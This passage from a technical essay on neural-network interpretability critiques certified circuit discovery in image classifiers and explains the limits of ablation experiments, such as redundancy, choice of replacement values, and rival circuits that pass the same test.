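However, the threshold removes rare cues, whether or not they are relevant. If 45 of the 50 photographs showed muddy water, the threshold would keep a unit for muddy water as readily as one for teeth. Classifiers do learn such cues. *Natural Adversarial Examples* (Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) describes networks that associate snow with shovels and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds. Like the averaging in Cross-Layer Attribution, the threshold could also discard a unit for a real but uncommon feature, such as the open roof of a car.

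### What the guarantee covers

The "certified" in the name refers to a mathematical guarantee about edits to the set of photographs, where each edit adds, deletes or swaps one photograph.

Suppose someone swaps one of the 50 photographs. The method deletes that photograph in 60% of runs, and those runs give the same result as before. Only the other 40% can change. If the algorithm chose a unit in more than 95% of runs before the swap, it must still choose it in more than 95 − 40 = 55%, which is a majority. After two swaps, the method deletes both photographs in only 0.6² = 36% of runs. The other 64% could all change, so the guaranteed share falls to 31%, which is not a majority.

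In general, let τ be the threshold, p the deletion rate and r the number of edits. A certified unit keeps its majority as long as

τ − (1 − p^r) ≥ 0.5

The largest whole number r that satisfies this is

r = ⌊log(1.5 − τ) / log p⌋

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, this gives log(0.55)/log(0.6) ≈ 1.17, which rounds down to 1, so the circuit is stable under one edit.

Anani and colleagues prove only that each certified unit keeps its majority, which is weaker than their stated guarantee that the certified circuit stays the same. A unit whose share fell from 96% to 56% would keep its majority but miss the 95% threshold, so rerunning the method on the edited set would drop it from the circuit.

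One edit to a set of 50 photographs is also a small change. A higher deletion rate allows more edits but leaves fewer photographs. At a rate of 0.99, the formula gives 59 edits, but a set of 50 would have half a photograph left on average. With 1,000 photographs per class, about ten remain, and Anani and colleagues found that circuits certified for 59 edits still beat ordinary ones on every collection they tried.

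They also ran the procedure 40 times with different random deletions. For the average class, the overlap between the resulting circuits was 0.97. Because every run used the same 50 photographs, this shows only that 1,000 repetitions are enough to average out the random deletions, not that new photographs would give similar circuits. In a harder test, they searched for each circuit again using a different collection of images. Certified circuits usually overlapped more than ordinary ones did, even though they were smaller and small sets share fewer members by chance.

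### How can part of a network beat the whole?

The main experiments use ResNet-101, a deeper version of ResNet-50. The discovery algorithm gives each unit a relevance score, a kind of attribution, and keeps the same fraction of units at each depth. Anani and colleagues found the circuits for 100 classes from ordinary ImageNet photographs, then ran each circuit on photographs of its own class. The table gives the average accuracy, with the share of units kept in brackets.

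| Photographs | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.78 | 0.83 (70%) | 0.95 (34%) |
| ImageNet-A: photographs that fooled ResNet-50 | 0.07 | 0.60 (40%) | 0.94 (34%) |
| OOD-CV: unusual settings, poses and weather | 0.20 | 0.73 (40%) | 0.93 (27%) |
| ImageNet-C: blurred photographs | 0.57 | 0.72 (70%) | 0.92 (42%) |

On ImageNet-A, the certified circuits appear to do better than people, even though the full network almost always gets these pictures wrong. Hendrycks and colleagues built the collection by discarding every photograph that their ResNet-50 models named correctly, which reduced 81,413 pictures of dragonflies, for example, to 80. They estimate that people name about 90% of the collection correctly.

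The circuits have an advantage, though, because someone has to know that a photograph shows a crocodile before running the crocodile circuit on it. Neither the full network nor a person looking at the same photograph is given that information.

The score also uses only photographs of the circuit's own class, so a network that answered "crocodile" to every photograph would score 100% on crocodiles. A set of 100 such networks, one for each class, would score 100% on the whole test without recognising anything.

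A real circuit need not be that crude to benefit. In this example with invented class scores, the crocodile circuit leaves the score for "crocodile" unchanged and lowers the scores of its rivals:

| Photograph | Network | Score for "crocodile" | Highest rival | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile near a heron | Full | 5 | Heron, 6 | Heron |
| Crocodile near a heron | Circuit only | 5 | Heron, 1 | Crocodile |
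| Canoe | Full | 2 | Canoe, 6 | Canoe |
| Canoe | Circuit only | 2 | Canoe, 1 | Crocodile |

The circuit corrects the mistake on the first photograph and makes a new one on the second for the same reason. The published score would include only the correction.

Anani and colleagues found that accuracy rises as a circuit grows, peaks and then falls. They suggest a more favourable explanation, that the units added after the peak respond to spurious or competing features. That may well be right for an image of a crocodile near a heron, where the heron is a distraction. But units that detect canoes also compete with the crocodile class, and the network needs them to avoid classifying a canoe as a crocodile.

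#### Is there a test for false positives?

The obvious check is to run the crocodile circuit on photographs of other things and count how often it answers "crocodile". The appendices of the final paper don't report this. An earlier version, from February 2026, comes closer. It reports how often each circuit correctly named photographs from the other classes:

| ResNet-101 on ImageNet | Own class | Other classes |
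|---|---|---|
| Full network | 81% | 83% |
| Ordinary circuits, chosen by relevance | 86% | 67% |
| Certified circuits, chosen by relevance | 96% | 1% |
| Certified circuits, chosen by activation | 84% | 65% |

The paper treats the drop to 1% as a sign that the circuits are specific to their classes. But a network that always answered "crocodile" would show almost the same pattern, scoring 100% on crocodile photographs and 0% on the others. The figures don't show whether each circuit labelled the other photographs as its own class or gave many different wrong answers.

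The strongest results come from relevance, the scoring method most likely to favour a class, which fits the idea of bias. Relevance picks units that contribute to the class score, whereas activation picks units that are merely active. In the final version, certification raised accuracy on ImageNet-A from 0.60 to 0.94 with relevance, but only from 0.20 to 0.36 with activation.

Anani and colleagues use ImageNet-O, which partly tests for false positives, although they don't present it that way. It contains 2,000 pictures of things outside the 1,000 ImageNet classes, such as a T-Rex, which looks rather like the ImageNet class triceratops. Any label the score counts as correct therefore names an object that is not in the picture. The full network gave that label 81% of the time, ordinary circuits 93% and certified circuits 98%. A higher figure is worse for these pictures, although the paper lists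 it as an improvement in accuracy. These are not typical false-positive rates, because Hendrycks and colleagues chose pictures for ImageNet-O that a ResNet-50 confidently mistook for an ImageNet class. A crocodile circuit might do much better on pictures of objects that look nothing like crocodiles, such as teapots.

Even a count of false positives could underrate a good circuit. The network must always choose one of its classes, so if keeping only the crocodile circuit silences all the units for canoes, the network may label a canoe "crocodile" even though the crocodile score is very low. A better test would compare the crocodile score on images of crocodiles with the score on all other images. If it is reliably higher on crocodiles, the circuit can recognise them, whatever label the network gives a canoe. Bau and colleagues' test on ski resorts also avoids most of the problem, because a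 network that always answered "ski resort" would be right only 50% of the time.

#### Other reasons for caution

For ordinary ImageNet, Anani and colleagues tested the circuits on the same 50 photographs per class that they had used to find them. This problem probably extends to ImageNet-C, which consists of blurred copies of ImageNet photographs, but not to ImageNet-A, whose photographs came from elsewhere. Anani and colleagues also report each method at its best circuit size for each collection, which makes all the circuits look somewhat better than they would at a size fixed in advance.

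The circuits are also less isolated than the percentages suggest. The test silences units at only four points in ResNet-101, and all the layers between those points continue to process the input they receive. A circuit with 34% of the units therefore still uses every layer in the network.

I think the experiment shows that a minority of units at these four points is enough to make the network give most photographs of a class that class's label. It doesn't yet show that those units can distinguish the class from others.

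### Matching the network, mistakes included

A circuit that scores 0.94 on photographs where the full network scores 0.07 is also a poor explanation of the full network, which gets those photographs wrong. The definition of faithfulness that Żukowska and colleagues use doesn't rule out such a circuit, because it only limits how far a circuit's score may fall below the full network's.

The proofs of Hadad and colleagues set a stricter standard, because they limit the difference between the two sets of class scores in both directions. Even a circuit that corrected the network's mistakes would fail. The proofs cover slight changes to the image, whereas Certified Circuits covers edits to the set of examples.

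They apply the same idea to the units outside the circuit. A keep-only test has to give those units some value, and a circuit that works when they are all zero might fail at other values. In the stricter version, the outside units may take any values they could have on images close to the original ones, and the circuit must match the network for all of those values. In tests on four small datasets, 38% to 58% of circuits found by zeroing the outside units passed, depending on the dataset, as did 33% to 63% of those found by setting them to their averages. Searching with a proof at every step gave circuits of about the same size, and all of them passed. But on small photographs of objects, this search took about 90 minutes per circuit, compared with a fraction of a second for the searches without proofs.

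Their work also connects the keep-only test with the removal experiments. They call a group of units a blocking set if no circuit works without at least one of them. In the car example, the smallest blocking sets are {number plate, windows} and {number plate, wheels}. The smallest group that includes a member of every blocking set is the number-plate unit alone, which is also the smallest circuit that passes the keep-only test. Hadad and colleagues prove that the two always match, provided that adding units to a working circuit never breaks it. Someone who knew every blocking set could therefore work out the smallest circuit that passes the test.

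In their experiments, they searched for blocking sets of up to three parts and used them to calculate a minimum size for any working circuit. Some of the circuits they had found by removing parts one at a time were exactly that size, so no smaller circuit could exist. The calculation would not work for the accuracy score in Certified Circuits, though, because adding units to a circuit often lowers that score.

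### Beyond convolution

The advantage of certification nearly disappears in a vision transformer. When Anani and colleagues repeated their tests on ViT-B/16, the best accuracies of certified and ordinary circuits were within about two percentage points of each other on every collection.

Żukowska and colleagues get better results in transformers by choosing connections instead of units. In their method, Vi-CD, connections outside the circuit aren't silenced, but carry the signal they would carry for a copy of the photograph in which software has painted over the object and left the background. In a ViT-B trained on ImageNet, circuits with fewer than 10% of the connections classified photographs of their class almost perfectly, and a gradient-based method needed about ten times as many connections to do as well. Because the background still reaches the network from outside the circuit, the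 test shows that the circuit can supply the evidence for the object, but not that it would work without the background. They used only photographs that the full network classifies correctly, so a circuit could not be more accurate than the network. They also joined the circuits for two classes in CLIP, and the combination could tell photographs of the two classes apart without further training, which a network biased towards one class could not do. But the ten classes they used, such as churches and golf balls, are easy to distinguish, and two breeds of dog would be a much harder test.

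## What can removing units not tell us?

When researchers switch off a unit and the network still names the dog, they may conclude that the unit plays no part in recognising dogs. A toy network with two units shows how this can go wrong:

dog score = 1 − ReLU(1 − A − B)

On a photograph of a dog, units A and B are both 1. As in the earlier example min(1, a + b), removing either unit alone leaves the score at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. An experimenter who tested one unit at a time would rule out both, even though the score depends only on them.

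### Missed causes

Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, traces the problem to the idea behind these experiments that A causes an effect if the effect would not have happened without A. In a standard example of what philosophers call overdetermination, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock is enough to break it. The bottle would still have broken if only one of them had thrown, so by this definition neither rock caused it to break.

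In a related case, pre-emption, one cause keeps another from acting. Suppose A is 1 on a photograph of a dog, and

B = 0.8 × ReLU(1 − A)
dog score = A + B

Suppose unit B is normally 0 and the score is 1. Removing unit A turns B on, so the score falls only to 0.8. Removing B alone changes nothing. Judged by these separate removals, A seems to supply a fifth of the score and B none of it, yet removing both lowers the score to 0. The backup components in GPT-2 small work roughly like this, and *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes similar self-repair between whole layers of a language model.

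Mueller's examples come from language models, but the argument applies to any network in which extra input can stop making a difference. A ReLU is enough to make this possible. It is less clear how often overdetermination happens in trained networks, and Mueller concedes that nobody has yet found a true case in a large language model. Each component usually adds something of its own, so removing it has at least a small effect.

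Image classifiers show signs of redundancy. Morcos and colleagues studied dropout, a training technique that switches off a random fraction of the units at each step. They reasoned that a network could withstand dropout by copying information into several units, but would need only enough copies to withstand the fraction used in training. In their tests on handwritten digits, networks that had to memorise random labels lost little accuracy until the share of removed units passed that fraction, and then became much more sensitive to removal than networks trained on the true labels. We would expect this pattern if the networks had made just enough copies.

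In modern networks, removing parts one at a time can greatly understate the effect of removing them together. Kousar and Zia (2026), in *Size-Matched Nulls Reveal What Block Ablation Measures in MambaVision*, removed whole blocks from a classifier that combines attention with Mamba, another way of passing information between patches. When they removed its six attention blocks one at a time, the drops in accuracy added up to about 3 percentage points. Removing all six together lowered accuracy by 20.6 points. For the six Mamba blocks, the figures were about 1.1 and 3.9 points. A block is much larger than a unit, so these results don't show how redundant single units are, but they fit Shah and colleagues' finding that the effects of single removals poorly predict the effect of removing many filters.

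There are too many combinations of units to test them all, so Mueller also recommends switching units on where they are normally off. In the first toy network, A and B are both 0 on a photograph of a teapot, and the dog score is 0. Setting A to 1 raises the score to 1, and so does setting B to 1. These two tests find both causes without changing A and B together. The same procedure would work in a convolutional network, but the unit's new activation would need a plausible position and shape as well as a plausible size.

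### Chains whose ends seem unconnected

Mueller uses an example to show that dependence doesn't always pass along a chain. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but would also have survived if the boulder had never moved.

The same thing can happen in a classifier. Suppose a unit F responds to fur. Fur counts against "dog" because it might be a rug, unless a second unit S cancels this effect:

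S = F
dog score = 1 − ReLU(F − S)

For a photograph of a dog, F and S are both 1 and the score is 1. Removing S lowers the score to 0. Removing F also turns off S, but the score stays at 1. So S depends on F and the score depends on S, but the score doesn't depend on F. A search that keeps only units whose removal changes the output would include S but leave out F, which activates it.

Mueller found a gap of this kind in a published circuit for continuing numbered lists in a small language model. An important feature appeared in the circuit with no inputs, because the search had kept only components that affect the model's answer. Mueller repeated the search with that feature's activation as the target and found a chain from detectors for particular numbers, to detectors for lists of numbers, to detectors for increasing sequences.

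From the start, vision researchers have often studied how units affect a later unit rather than the class score. The 2020 car circuit ends at a car unit, and it shows how window and wheel detectors affect that unit, whether or not they affect the class score. Joining such links into a longer chain is difficult because a unit in mixed4b can affect a unit in mixed4d through any of the 512 units in mixed4c, and some of these routes may cancel others. Unless the whole effect passes through one intermediate unit, an experimenter has to test directly how the first unit affects the last.

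### What should replace the unit's activation?

To remove a unit, an experimenter has to replace its output with some number. Zero is the most common choice, but the unit may never output zero on its own.

Imagine a network that tells dogs from cats. One unit outputs 5 on every dog and 4 on every cat, and the network compares the two classes with

dog score − cat score = 2h − 9 + e

Here h is the unit's activation and e is the evidence from everything else, which is +2 on dogs and −2 on cats. A positive result means "dog". On a photograph of a dog:

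| Value of h | Result | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Its own value, 5 | 3 | Dog |
| Zero | −7 | Cat |
| The mean over dogs and cats, 4.5 | 2 | Dog |
| Its value on a cat, 4 | 1 | Dog |

Zeroing the unit makes it look decisive, although the unit adds little information about dogs and cats. Most of the damage comes from removing a constant signal that the rest of the network relies on.

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* describes a case in a language model that answers questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 selected neurons reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. But replacing the 12 activations with their values from other questions barely changed the preference. The neurons had almost the same activations whatever the question, so they probably carried little information about any particular capital.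 The comparison with random neurons could not have revealed this.

#### Means and values from other images

The mean can also be a value that no input produces. Mueller mentions a pair of neurons whose joint activations all lie on a circle, with their mean at the centre. A value from another image is at least one that the unit really takes, and *The Hydra Effect* calls this probably the most principled choice.

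Replacing a unit's value with its mean can give a different result from replacing it with values from random photographs, even on average. Suppose a unit's value h is 0 on half of the photographs and 2 on the other half, and a later unit computes ReLU(h − 1). If we set h to its mean of 1, the later unit always outputs 0. If we use values of h from random photographs, it outputs 0 half the time and 1 half the time, so its average output is 0.5.

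Both methods remove only what varies across the chosen images, as *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out. They can therefore miss units in a circuit for a single class. If a unit outputs 1 on every photograph of a dog, its mean over those photographs is 1, and replacing its activation with that mean changes nothing. The experimenter would have to include images of other classes to find out whether the unit helps to recognise dogs.

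#### The value that does least damage

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a unit's value can damage a network's predictions. Deletion removes the unit's information about the input, while spoofing adds misleading information, as when the replacement value suggests a cat but the other units indicate a dog. To measure how much the network needs a unit's information, an experimenter should keep spoofing as low as possible.

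Their method, optimal ablation, replaces the activation with the constant

a* = the value of a that minimises the average of L(M_a(x), M(x))

M(x) is the network's normal output on input x, M_a(x) is its output with the unit fixed at a, and L measures the difference between them. In the dog and cat example, a* is 4.5 if there are equal numbers of each and L is the squared difference.

No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average than a*. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and each constant does at least as much damage as a*, so an average over several of them does too. Since a* already removes everything the unit indicates about the particular input, any extra damage from another method must be spoofing.

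Li and Janson compared the methods on the components of GPT-2 small, using the task of choosing which person receives a gift. For the median component, optimal ablation did 11% as much damage as zeroing, 33% as much as using the mean, and 18% as much as using values from other inputs. So in this model, most of a typical component's apparent importance under zeroing came from spoofing. The same definition would work for an image classifier, but the best constant also depends on the chosen images. The best constant could be the value that indicates a dog if all the images were photographs of dogs.

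#### Tests on image classifiers

Zeroing seems to be less of a problem in some image classifiers. Morcos and colleagues found that fixing a unit at its mean harmed performance more than setting it to zero, so they used zero in all their experiments. This is probably because ReLU units often output zero anyway. If a wheel unit outputs 8 on 5% of photographs and 0 on the rest, its mean is 0.4, a value it never outputs. Setting it to zero leaves it unchanged on 95% of photographs.

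In a vision transformer, the choice made little difference. Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, replaced the activations of a random half of the units in its attention layers and tested it on 1,000 ImageNet photographs:

| Replacement | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 80.3% |
| Zero | 48.7% |
| Mean | 48.7% |
| Most common value | 47.7% |
| Values from images of random pixels | 39.3% |

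The differences between the first three replacements were no larger than chance would produce. Most of these units have activations centred on zero, so zero and the mean are nearly the same. The last replacement did more damage, but it used values from random pixels, which are a questionable guide to a unit's normal activation.

So zeroing probably distorts the removal results for convolutional networks less than those for GPT-2. But it is a bigger problem when many units are removed together. A photograph may leave most of a layer at zero, but some of the units outside a small circuit will nearly always be active. A keep-only test sets all the outside units to zero, which probably no photograph does. Hadad and colleagues found that many circuits that passed with the outside units at zero could fail when those units took other realistic values.

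### Would any disturbance do the same damage?

Even a well-chosen replacement changes the numbers that later layers receive, and some places in a network may be sensitive to any change. Kousar and Zia tested for this with a control that changes the same layer by the same total amount but distributes the change differently across its units. If replacing a block's output with its mean changes three units by 3, 0 and −1, the control might change them by 0, −1 and 3. The control's change has no connection with what the block computed.

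In the smallest MambaVision model, removing a block lowered accuracy by 0.34 percentage points on average, and the control, a random disturbance, lowered it by almost the same amount. For single blocks, the drop therefore reflects the block's place in the network more than its content. In DeiT-Small, an ordinary vision transformer, removal lowered accuracy significantly more than the control did in five of twelve layers, by up to 4.2 points. But in the first layer, the control lowered accuracy by 10.1 points and removal by only 1.4, so a careless control can also exaggerate the damage from a random disturbance.

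The control also helps check the evidence for redundancy. When Kousar and Zia disturbed all six attention blocks together, using the same rearrangement for all the blocks at each stage of the network, accuracy fell by 7.8 points. Removing the blocks lowered it by 20.6 points, so the group must carry information that the network needs. The evidence was weaker for pairs of blocks, because the control reproduced most of the extra damage from removing two blocks together, and only one of the four strongest pairs clearly did worse than its control.

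### Different circuits can pass the same test

Suppose a network has two internal units, A and B, that both copy its input, and the network outputs 1 if either unit is 1. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses this example to show that keeping only some units and removing the rest can't always identify a single circuit. A alone reproduces the network's output, and so do B alone and the two together. Choosing the smallest circuit still leaves a tie between A and B.

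We can distinguish the circuits by comparing how they respond when units are removed. If the input is 1 and the experimenter removes A, the full network still outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only A outputs 0. Similarly, the circuit that contains only B outputs 0 when the experimenter removes B, so only the circuit with both units behaves like the network. Choosing a set of removals that can distinguish all the rival circuits is an unsolved problem in large networks, where backups may be active on only some inputs.

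In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) counted the competing explanations for networks small enough to search completely. One network, which computed XOR with two hidden layers of three units each, contained 85 different circuits that each performed the task perfectly. On average, there were 536 ways to interpret every unit in a circuit as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations.

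The number of possible explanations rose with the size of the network and fell as the team trained it on more tasks at once, up to four. An ImageNet classifier is much larger but also has to separate 1,000 classes, so results from the toy networks don't show which effect would be stronger. The team found the same problem in a larger network that tells handwritten 0s from 1s, where the last few layers alone contained 3,209 circuits that reproduced what those layers compute.

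Many of these circuits may differ only in details. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) therefore uses the term "strong non-uniqueness" only when two circuits both perform nearly as well as the full model but overlap little. The circuits that Żukowska and colleagues found for a single class in vision transformers are a mild case by this standard, because their overlap was 0.6 to 0.8. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* reports results closer to strong non-uniqueness. It tested every subset of 12 selected neurons on questions that a language model has to answer in two steps. In 17 of the 28 cases where changing all 12 neurons flipped the answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each flip it alone.

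#### Different circuits or different methods?

Two circuits can contain different parts and still carry out the same computation. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying an earlier sequence. They used common words to find some circuits and rare words to find others. The connections found with one group of words also helped with the others, even though the circuits looked specialised. In all but the smallest model, a shared core achieved at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Even repeated searches with the same kind of words returned different circuits.

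They also found that a common way of testing circuits can hide such differences. Accuracy can be up to 85 percentage points higher when a test keeps every outgoing connection of each selected component than when it keeps only the connections in the circuit. The same objection applies to tests that keep only selected whole units in a vision network, because they also keep connections that aren't in the circuit diagram.

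Sun and Toneva ask whether two networks use the same method, even when nobody knows what the method is. They make a variant of each network by altering parts outside its circuit, which should leave the method unchanged. Then they compare internal activations. The score is 0 if a network is always more similar to its own variant than to the other network, and 1 if it is more similar to each equally often.

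To check the score, Sun and Toneva built networks that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Some networks sorted the list and others counted. The average score was 0.43 between different sorting methods, but only 0.01 between sorting and counting. The theory doesn't depend on the type of input, so researchers could try it on two image classifiers. If the score were high, they would still have to work out what method the classifiers share.

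Méloux and colleagues suggest that rival explanations may not matter if the aim is practical. Someone who wants to stop CLIP from reading misleading notes needs a circuit whose removal does that, even if removing another circuit would have worked too. But if the aim is to establish that a network recognises dogs by joining a snout to a head, passing a removal test isn't enough when a rival explanation would also pass.

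### Which property does the network use?

If removing a circuit makes a network misname every breed of dog but still name teapots correctly, the circuit might detect either heads or fur, since nearly every dog in ImageNet has both. Żukowska and colleagues found that the circuits for two breeds of corgi share more connections with each other than with the circuit for revolvers. They take this as a sign that the network reuses computations for similar classes, but the shared part could detect heads, coats or short legs.

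Neuroscientists face the same difficulty when they infer what a brain region does from what people can no longer do after it is damaged. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested this reasoning on a chip that engineers already understood. They simulated the chip, which was used in early home computers and games consoles, removed its transistors one at a time, and checked whether it could still run each of three video games. Some removals stopped only one game. Calling such a transistor a "Donkey Kong transistor" would be wrong, because transistors are switches that help perform general operations such as addition, and one game happened to depend on that switch in a way the others did not.

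Full access to a system helps only if researchers use it for experiments that separate the possible explanations. Artificial networks may be much easier to study than brains because, as Mueller notes, researchers can read and change any activation. But Jonas and Kording had full access to their simulated chip too.

To separate heads from fur, they could render four versions of the same scene, with the same pose and lighting: an ordinary dog, a dog with a smooth plastic coat, a furry body with no head, and a smooth body with no head. They would run the network on the ordinary dog, but patch in the circuit's activations from each of the other versions. If the circuit contributes 2 points to a dog score of 5, the possible results are:

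| Source of the circuit's activations | Circuit detects heads | Circuit detects fur | Circuit needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head and fur | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Head, no fur | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Fur, no head | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Neither | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Ordinary removal would give 3 in every column. Patching gives a different pattern for each explanation because it changes one property at a time. It also tests what the network uses, whereas recording the circuit's activations on the four scenes would show only what the circuit responds to. Patching could still miss a head circuit that has a backup, so researchers would have to patch any likely backups too.

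*Naturally Computed Scale Invariance in the Residual Stream of ResNet18* (2025) reports a similar experiment, which tested whether certain units help the network to recognise objects whatever their size. If so, removing these units should do more harm on enlarged or shrunken photographs than on ordinary ones. The experimenters compared them with random units whose removal did even more damage on ordinary photographs, so that a larger general effect couldn't explain the result. Removing the size-tolerant units did disproportionate damage when the photographs changed size, as predicted.
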